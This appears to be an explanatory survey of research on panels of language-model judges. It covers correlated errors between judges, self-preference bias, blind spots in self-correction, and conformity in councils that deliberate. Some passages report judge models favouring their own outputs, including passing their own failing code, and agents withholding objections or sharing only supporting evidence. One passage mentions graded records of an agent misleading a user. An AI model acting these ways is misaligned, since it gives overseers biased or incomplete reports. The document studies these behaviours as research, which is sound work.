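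Kohli tried to make the judges more independent by changing how he asked. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When he asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. He suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. That would be a problem for design reviews, which consist almost entirely of reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show why the correlation rose.

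Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Two pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but the three most similar pairs in the panel were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than an average group of seven from the same panel. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

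Another approach is to change how the votes are combined. Kohli tried giving more weight to judges with better records, and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using an answer key. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any set of questions, and on MNLI Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. As one might expect, a method that infers skill from agreement tends to give more weight to judges that make the popular mistake. Weights designed to cancel correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the panel's accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

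Better ways of combining scores do help when some judges fail outright, for example because a program can't read a judge's reply and records a score of zero. One such score can move an average a long way. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, and got much more accurate results when they deliberately corrupted some of the scores. But the method relies on most of the judges being roughly right, so it doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake.

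### How far to trust the figure of two votes

Some of the errors Kohli counted are debatable. Given the sentence "A man plays guitar on a stage", some people will say that "A musician performs for an audience" follows, and others will object that the first sentence doesn't mention an audience. When people split almost evenly between two answers, a judge that gives the slightly less popular one has hardly made a mistake. On the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's answer, and on 22 of those questions no answer had the support of half the annotators.

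However, ambiguity doesn't explain the result. Kohli repeated the calculation for the 179 MNLI questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where a human majority doesn't determine the correct answer, they were equivalent to 1.99. The 94% figure for independent judges on MNLI is easier to doubt, because it is hard to see how any panel could be right that often on questions that split people almost evenly.

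Another reasonable worry is the models' age, because GPT-4o and several of the others were no longer leading models when the study appeared. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a much newer panel, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, on the same three language-inference sets. By Kohli's formula, their 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, so this larger, newer panel provided no more independence than Kohli's nine judges.

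Li and colleagues also show that how independent the judges appear depends on what the panel is for. Kohli's error vectors treat every wrong answer alike. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, two judges that pick the second and third labels both get a 1, although they disagree. When the goal was to reproduce the whole spread of human opinion, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would. When Li and colleagues measured only how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, the panel matched 4.2 to 6.5 human answers. So the models differ from one another more than the figure of two votes suggests, but much of that variety doesn't bring the panel's combined answer closer to human opinion.

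Kohli's comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. He estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But he drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each question instead of following the same ten people throughout. A fixed group of ten, especially colleagues with the same training, would carry the same habits from one question to the next. The comparison also favors people because it defines the most common human answer as correct, so mistakes shared by most models count as errors but mistakes shared by most people don't. Human panels may well be more independent than model panels, but this comparison can't show by how much.

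The limitation that matters most for panels that review themselves is that all four of Kohli's tasks have short answers from a fixed list. He notes that correlation could differ when models assess open-ended text or code. Nobody has measured the effective number of votes in a design review. If his MNLI correlations carried over, six models would count as about two independent votes. With the invented approval rates from the previous section, two independent yes votes would raise the chance that a design is good from 50% to about 53%.

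### The same mistakes in other settings

The broadest evidence of shared errors predates Kohli's study. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used the published answers of hundreds of models to thousands of exam questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

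Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The differences between models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel made up of the best model from each leading laboratory may therefore contain the models whose remaining mistakes are most alike.

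Kim and colleagues also show that a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading. In their tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often by the most when those models came from the judge's own family.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied the case that worries users most, in which every judge accepts a false statement. They took true statements from a fact-checking collection and made them false by changing a number or replacing a name with a plausible alternative. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) then decided from memory whether each statement was true. The correlation between their mistakes was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, close to Kohli's figure. To exclude statements that were too hard, Zhou and Lin counted unanimous mistakes only on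 statements that GPT-4o recognised as false. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the false numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent judges, and 3.1% of the false names, 18 times the expected rate.

A common safeguard is to call in a person whenever the judges disagree, but it can't catch any of these cases because the judges agree. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trustworthy source text for each statement, however, none of the corrupted statements got past all three. The test was easy in one respect, because the source usually contradicted the altered word directly. But the result was similar for scientific claims, where nobody had written the source with the claim in mind. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims from memory, and none after reading the abstract of the relevant paper.

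Larger models weren't safer. A panel of them, two with about 70 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 claims from memory. Having a source didn't always help either. In another test, where the false statements contradicted themselves, the small panel accepted 1.3% of them from memory but 13.8% when it also had a source to compare them with. Apparently the judges checked the statements against the source and missed the contradictions. A panel reviewing its own design might make a similar mistake if it has a good description of the system and only checks that the parts match.

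*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a quite different kind of judge would make different mistakes. It compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer rather than text, with fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models judged essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and other work that people had already graded against a list of criteria.

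On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts. Independent judges with the same general habits would have done so about 50% of the time. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the mistakes nearly as often, and no jury made from the judges was clearly better than its best member.

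Part of this overlap may come from the labels. Of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong and that several people had graded, the graders disagreed with each other on 62. The human graders may also have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models, such as how good an essay has to be for the top grade. In that case the judges' instructions all had the same gap, which would be much easier to fix than a bias they all learned in training. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data can't separate these explanations.

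### Why different families help so little

Correlation is only part of what determines how often two judges are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as the sum of two terms:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The symbols p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 25% of false claims, two models with independent errors would both accept 6.25% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this share to 13%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 11%. So a substantial drop in correlation lowers the share by only two percentage points, and using a less accurate model to get that drop could easily cancel the gain.

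Gorbett and colleagues found roughly the same thing with 15 open models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

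They also offer a check that needs no answer key, which is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The share of such cases is the minimum rate at which they agree on a wrong answer. The true rate may be much higher, because the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

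### Panels that did better

The best case for panels comes from *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). It used seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, to judge whether product listings supported given facts, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so by Kohli's formula the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the panel agreed with the reference labels 95% of the time and beat each of its judges. Three models from different companies reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts, so varying the company helped more than varying the prompt.

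The 95% is partly circular, because the researchers accepted most of the reference labels without human review when the panel agreed with the program that had generated them. Better evidence comes from an expert who audited 400 of those accepted labels and overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. With a sample of 100, the true error rate for unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%, but that is far lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's study. The task probably explains much of the difference, because the judges could find the answer in the listing they were given, much as Zhou and Lin's judges could once they had a source to read.

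Other results also favour variety, with smaller or less certain gains. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), a vote among different models answered 91.9% of legal questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for the best panel made from a single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best panel of five models scored 92.5% on bioengineering questions, and the best single model scored 90%. One of the five had only 0.8 billion parameters and presumably helped because it made mistakes the others didn't. In both cases the researchers reported the best of many combinations they tried, so some of the advantage may be luck.

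*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a panel should consist of the most accurate models if judges' errors are independent. This rule fails when errors are correlated. From a pool of 32 judges, Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate and replaced one or two of them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety of the judges' errors, counted in human answers, rose by 25% to 56%. The improvement came from dropping strong models that duplicated one another.

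*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) supports the same approach on a larger scale. Panels chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The biggest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. There the diverse panels also gave slightly fewer correct answers and more often failed to reach a majority. That may be a good trade for a panel that has to approve or reject something, because people can see from a split vote that they need to look for themselves.

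## Twenty models that rank one another, and whether models favour their own work

In Karpathy's LLM Council, each member ranks a set of answers that includes its own. A member might favour its own answer, which could distort the ranking, as could mistakes that members share. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger panel of this kind in *Language Model Council*, in which 20 models wrote a test, took it and judged one another's answers. The members came from eight organisations and included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

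### A test that its takers wrote and marked

The test was about emotional intelligence, here meaning responding well to someone in a conflict with friends or family. The researchers started from short scenarios in an existing collection, such as a girl whose bullied brother begs her not to tell their parents. Each model expanded five scenarios into detailed dilemmas, and every model then answered all 100 in about 250 words each.

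Each judge compared the models' answers one at a time with answers from Qwen1.5-32B, the fixed opponent for every model. The judge explained its reasoning and then picked a winner. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so they saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers turned the wins into a score for each model, similar to a chess rating, and counted every judge's votes equally.

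For comparison, 102 people judged answers from nine of the 20 models. The council's ranking of those nine had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order. On a stricter measure of rank correlation the council scored 0.72, and the best of four established rankings scored 0.50. (Oddly, that was MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, and not either of the two rankings that focus on emotional intelligence.)

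The abstract describes the council as more consistent with people than any single judge. That is hard to reconcile with the result for one member, DBRX Instruct, whose correlation of 0.917 rounds to the council's 0.92. The council had a clearer advantage in telling models apart. Its scores put 90.5% of pairs of models in a definite order, compared with 50.5% for DBRX Instruct. But 20 judges cast 20 times as many votes as one, which narrows the margins of error even if all the judges share a bias.

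Agreement on single answers was much weaker. Two people preferred the same answer only 51.9% of the time, and the council's majority agreed with a person 54.2% of the time, hardly better than chance. The good ranking came from averaging thousands of noisy votes. A panel that reviews its own design doesn't have thousands of votes to average, because each member gives one opinion on one design.

Some of the ranking may also reflect habits that the judges share. They marked down short answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged only 115 words and came last, while its predecessor averaged 228 and came fourth. Human judges might also have ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro low, but it wasn't among the nine models they judged.

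Qwen1.5-110B won, ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect it had an unfair advantage because the fixed opponent was a smaller Qwen model. More judges wouldn't have fixed this, since the problem was in the contest's design.

### Twelve of the twenty judges

To measure self-preference, the researchers compared the score each model gave itself with the score the whole council gave it. Twelve of the 20 rated themselves higher than the council did. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because 12 or more would do so about a quarter of the time if each model were equally likely to rate itself above or below the council's score. The final ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers removed every verdict in which a model judged itself.

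Zhao and colleagues conclude that the council neutralises its members' biases, but much of this is due to its size. Suppose a member deserves third place and ranks itself first. On a panel of 20, this improves its average position by a tenth of a place. On a panel of four, like Karpathy's, it improves it by half a place, which could easily change the order. A small panel can avoid this by ignoring each member's ranking of itself. That would not remove any bias towards models from the same company, and the council of 20 had four models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

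### What hiding the names achieves

Karpathy's program replaces the models' names with letters before the members rank the answers. This should help if judges respond to what they are told about an answer's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The study used ten fairly recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 of 200 one-sentence descriptions of story elements, such as characters and events. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

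In one experiment, the prompt described each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect on the score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a smaller effect when Anthropic tested its own models as graders. The graders read records of an AI agent at work and scored how safely it had behaved. In some records the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record to Claude or to another leading model, though a small model that wasn't among the graders had produced them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the records labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version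 of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and could have been due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when reminded in the prompt that it was Claude.

The difference may come from the tasks. An agent that misleads a user has clearly done something wrong, but there is no reference answer for how original a set of story ingredients is. Labels probably matter more when a judge has little else to go on. A design review seems closer to the story task, and panel members often learn from the question that the design is their own panel's, which serves as a label. Someone who wants a more candid review could present the design as another team's.

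Hiding names doesn't remove a preference for the text itself, which neither of these label experiments measured. Chae and colleagues also had the models judge the selections without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose ratings hardly varied (at least 81% of each judge's ratings fell on two neighbouring scores). The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, though individual judges still varied a good deal in both directions.

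That result is encouraging, but the experiment removed all writing style by design, whereas each member of an ordinary council reads its own prose.

### Recognising a text, or just finding it familiar

One early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognising their own text tended to prefer it more strongly. This doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since something else about the text could cause both.

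Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in the same year, which is that judges like text they find familiar, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity shows how well it predicted the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, because it wrote the text by picking tokens to which it gave high probability.

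*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this familiarity extends to other models in the judge's family. It used four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from another model in its family. Those answers had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families.

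All four families showed some favouritism, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, when the scores a family's answers received from their own judge were compared with those from the other three judges. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families can mislead, because the answers differ in quality. The Yi judge awarded Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points and other families' answers an average of 50.1%. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, however, and the other three judges awarded them only 42.1%, which is 7.6 points less than the Yi judge did. The Qwen judge seemed to favour its family by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were the strongest, and comparison with the other judges reduces the gap to 7.6 points as well.

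Karpathy remarked that the members of his council were willing to rank other models' answers above their own. They may nonetheless have favoured their own work, because a member can put another model's answer first and still rate its own more highly than the other members do.

When Awuni and colleagues took into account how predictable each answer was to the judge, the effect of being in the same family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since it could be a proxy for some feature of style or content. If predictability is the cause, replacing names with letters won't help, because the text stays just as predictable.

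In the same experiment, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places, which is a bigger problem than favouritism. Newer judges may be more consistent, but anyone who runs a council can check by showing its members the answers in more than one order.

### When a model's own answer really is better

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

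Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution over another model's on a maths problem, its solution was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But on problems it got wrong and the other model got right, it still preferred its own solution 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because it seldom made mistakes on problems that the other models solved.

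Kim and colleagues showed that judges also accept other models' wrong answers when the judges make the same mistakes themselves. The 86% may therefore overstate favouritism, because a judge might have accepted the same wrong answer from any model.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than its opponent's, and replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also lost to that opponent. They measured how much more often the judge voted for its own bad answer than for the third model's. If it voted for both equally often, authorship wasn't the reason for the vote.

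They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and by Panickssery. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong maths answers 28.3% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. In the summary-writing test Panickssery used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

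Some models, mostly the stronger ones, were large exceptions to this average. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B 19 points more often. Each figure comes from only 50 to 60 questions, but both are well beyond what chance would explain. The control is imperfect, since two answers can be wrong in different ways and one may be easier to spot. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise.

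Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Hiding names or ignoring self-votes can only reduce the part of the effect that depends on who wrote the answer. A judge that accepts its own mistake because it can't recognise it will accept the same mistake from another member, and so will other members with the same gap in their knowledge. Most of the apparent self-preference in the earlier studies seems to be this failure to recognise mistakes, which is harder for a panel to eliminate.

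*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found stronger favouritism in a different kind of test, where judges checked outputs against a list of specific requirements that a program could also verify. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

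This ratio is less serious than it sounds, because it is possible only if GPT-5 wrongly passed other models' code on fewer than about 5% of the tests that the code failed. Difficulty may also explain some of it, because a strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where mistakes are hard to see, while weaker models also fail on easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty, but the figure of 20 comes from the comparison without that control. On a second test, which asked models to follow instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias towards themselves.

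They also tried a panel of five models from different families on the instruction-following test. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each member's own verdicts and less biased towards that member's outputs, but some bias remained.

Studies disagree on whether judges become fairer when they reason at length before voting. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their control in place, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal's team found no benefit from extra reasoning on the instruction-following test.

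### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

A model can also miss errors in its own output when it isn't comparing that output with anything else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether a model misses such errors because it lacks the knowledge to fix them or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has.

Tsui put the same error, in the same words, in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply begins with the statement that the answer is 3, so the model has to continue from there. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the reason can't be lack of knowledge.

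The size of this blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, on problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

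The 64.5% figure measures how much it matters where an error appears, not the share of their own errors that models miss, because Tsui planted the errors. It applies to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Reasoning models, which include most of today's leading systems, had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples hardly ever show a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while the examples used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections.

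Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, for logic and object-tracking problems, and a blind spot of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. No other team seems to have published a replication.

The test with real errors is more relevant to panels. Tsui showed models their own mistakes, presented as someone else's text, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of their errors that the models knew enough to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, which would fit what Roytburg's team found about judges.

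A council's ranking stage already resembles the version with the error in the user's message, because each member reads its own answer as part of a new prompt. The chair does not reread its final reply in this way in Karpathy's design, although a developer could easily add that step.

### One hidden cause

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why a model's review of its own work may add little. If a model has learned a rule of tax law incorrectly, it will get questions about that rule wrong and then approve those answers when it reviews them. The misunderstanding is a hidden cause of both the error and the failure to notice it.

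Let G be the model's answer, T whether that answer is correct, S the score from the review, and Z the hidden cause. The argument assumes that for someone who already knew G and Z, the score would reveal nothing more about whether the answer is correct. It follows that

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

The left side is how many bits of information the score adds about correctness for someone who has seen the answer. The right side is how many the hidden cause, Z, would add. Under the assumption, the score gives information about correctness only through Z, so it can't add more than Z would. The same limit applies to any number of reviews together.

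An invented example shows why repeating the review doesn't help much. A model answers 100 questions and then reviews its own answers. Ten of the questions depend on something it has learned wrongly, so it gets all ten wrong and always approves those answers. It gets 81 of the other 90 right and nine wrong. Each review approves every right answer and has a one in ten chance of approving each of these nine wrong ones. The share of right answers is 81% before any review and about 88% among the answers that pass one review. More reviews can't raise it above 89% (81 out of 91), because the ten answers based on what the model learned wrongly pass every time.

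A single review approves about 57% of wrong answers. If the reviews were independent, ten approvals in a row would make an answer 99.9% certain to be right.

The inequality by itself is weaker than the preprint suggests, because it only sets an upper limit, which can be high. If a hidden cause makes errors much more likely, knowing when it is at work would reveal a lot about whether an answer is correct. In the example, the review is of little use because the model approves the bad answers, and the inequality doesn't imply that it will.

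The assumption also fails whenever checking an answer doesn't depend on whatever caused the error. A model that makes a slip in solving an equation can catch it by putting its solution back into the equation. Brilliant accepts that tests, formal proofs and retrieved documents can get around the limit in this way. Few claims about a panel's design can be checked so easily from a description.

Brilliant suggests having the answer reviewed in a fresh conversation, without the reasoning that led to it, even if the same model does the reviewing. This makes sense for errors that come from the earlier reasoning, but a misunderstanding from training will still be there in the new conversation. Tsui's test with real errors gives a rough idea of the benefit, since presenting the errors as someone else's text led the models to catch at most about one in nine.

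## Councils that discuss before answering, and the ideas they drop

One member of a council may notice something the others missed. This helps the user only if it reaches the final answer, and the other members or the chair may drop it before then.

### What the chair leaves out

In *LLM councils show groupthink*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan (2026) measured how many good ideas from models' separate answers survive in a final answer. He collected answers from several models to sixteen open-ended prompts, half strategy problems and half writing tasks, and produced final answers from them in three ways. In plain blending, another model read the answers and wrote a combined version. In the council, which followed Karpathy's design, the members reviewed one another's answers before a chair wrote the final version. The third method was to pick the best answer and leave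 it unchanged.

Claude Sonnet split the answers into small separate ideas, and Krishnan grouped the ones that seemed to mean the same thing. Two judge models rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether a council had kept them. Of the good ideas that only one model had, blending kept 22%, the council kept 24% and picking one answer kept about 37%. The council kept about a third of the good ideas that several models had, so peer review seems to have favoured ideas that were already popular.

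One of the lost ideas, from an incident report, was that risks a company has logged and then put off are more dangerous than unknown ones, because the log creates a false sense of control. Krishnan found that the combined answers usually read better than the originals, which makes such losses easy to overlook.

Picking one answer does well partly because of arithmetic. Krishnan seems to have started from three answers each time, so a random pick would keep about a third of the ideas that only one model had. It should also keep at least two thirds of the ideas that two or more models had, yet he reports 24%. This may be because he had few shared ideas to count, or because the matching of ideas to final answers missed some. The council's preference for shared ideas is therefore uncertain. The evidence that it loses single-model ideas looks stronger, though missed matches could account for some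 of that loss too, since a chair rewords what it keeps.

The test is also partly circular, because models wrote the ideas, sorted them and decided which were good. If models tend to favor a certain kind of clever remark, the judges will count those remarks as good ideas and the council will score lower for omitting them. Krishnan chose this method to avoid human rating, so it isn't known whether human readers would have considered the dropped ideas a loss.

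This matters for a design review because only one member may notice a serious flaw. One model, Gemini, found that nightowlcoder's plan left the login code unguarded, and a chair writing a balanced summary could easily have dropped that finding. If chairs kept such findings at the rate in Krishnan's test, readers would see about one in four. Nobody has measured the rate for design reviews, and a chair told to list every reported fault would presumably keep more.

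A finding that only one member reports is also more likely to be a false alarm, so a chair has some reason to be cautious. A better solution is to show these findings separately and let someone check them. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber*, a tool for reviewing code with several models, separates points the models agree on, points they disagree on, and points only one of them raised.

### Picking an answer or debating it

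Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report a much larger advantage for picking one answer. Five small models from different companies answered 270 questions, and GPT-4o picked the best answer to each. This method won 82.5% of the time against three kinds of deliberation. The most successful of those was a debate in which each answer had a defender and GPT-4o chose the winner at the end. It won 13.8% of the time and used about two and a half times as many tokens. (The four methods' win rates add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of a single contest.)

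These results are weak evidence against deliberation, because GPT-4o also judged the contest. It was comparing an answer it had picked itself with answers that mostly came from other methods, and it would tend to favor its own choice. The other two methods hardly involved deliberation. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, ranked or scored the five answers, and the top one became the final answer. These methods won only 3.2% and 0.6% of the time, although they also chose among answers from the same five models.

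Kaushal and Singh had a researched reference answer for every question, but they report wins rather than how often each method was correct. They checked GPT-4o's verdicts with a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed 68.4% of the time. Haiku was one of the five models that had written the answers, so it wasn't a neutral judge either.

Bertalanič and Fortuna provide better evidence, because they used maths and science questions with known answers. Ten copies of one small model worked on each question for three rounds and then voted. In the debate version, each copy saw the other nine copies' latest answers and reasoning. In the self-correction version, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In another version, the copies saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

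The researchers tested three models on two sets of questions. Debate never beat self-correction, though for Llama 3.1 8B the differences could be due to chance. On word problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen2.5-7B was right 58.8% of the time after debate, 61.0% after self-correction, and 63.2% after reading about unrelated problems. Debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction.

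A single answer from Qwen was right 25.6% of the time. Accuracy with debate was more than twice as high, but the extra attempts were enough to produce that gain, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have overstated the benefit of debate.

Ministral 3 8B did far worse on the same problems, scoring 20.7% after debate and 48.3% after self-correction. Copies that had the right answer dropped it 70% of the time after the others' work was added to their prompts. For 53% of the problems, at least one copy had the right answer, but it often lost the vote. The copies agreed less after debate than after self-correction, so groupthink wasn't the cause. They seem to have had trouble with the longer prompts.

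Qwen's copies behaved more like a group under pressure to agree. On the science questions, they gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect of debate, since copies of one model often agree anyway. An average of 81.7% of the copies gave the same answer after self-correction, without having seen one another's work, and debate raised this to 90.1%.

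### How a member gives up a right answer

Conformity means changing an answer to match the group's. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied it in people in the 1950s by having actors give an obviously wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe in steps how a council loses an objection. When a member thinks a design has a flaw but sees that most of the others have approved it, the member withholds its objection and states the majority's view with probability c. A member that has done this also adopts the majority's view as its own with probability a, and then no longer has an objection to raise.

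If the member states its objection instead, anyone who sees the disagreement may reconsider, including the member that objected. The symbol ρ stands for how readily members reconsider, and r is the chance that a member that reconsiders ends up with the right answer. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the number of members who are right by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

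The term ca is the loss from members that hide their objection and then abandon it, and (1 − c)γ is the gain from objections that members state openly. The correct minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Mansuri and colleagues give an example with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which makes γ 0.6 and c* about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 16% a round if members withhold 40% of their objections, but shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%. If reconsidering leads to the right answer no more than half the time, γ is zero or negative, and speaking up can't bring the group to the right answer.

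To estimate these rates, the researchers gave teams of agents puzzles in which each agent held different clues. In every round, they compared each agent's public answer with the answer it gave privately after being told nobody else would see it. They tested nine models. Discussion helped less the further withholding rose above the critical value, and agents withheld more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced four of the models to withhold every objection, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

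Models that reason before answering withheld fewer objections, but their private answers moved towards the majority more often. They also tended to share the evidence that supported their own choice and withhold the rest. Discussion helped the same models more when reasoning was switched off. This matters for councils that use today's leading models, because nearly all of those models reason by default. However, the agents exchanged short structured messages, and fuller arguments might have changed more answers.

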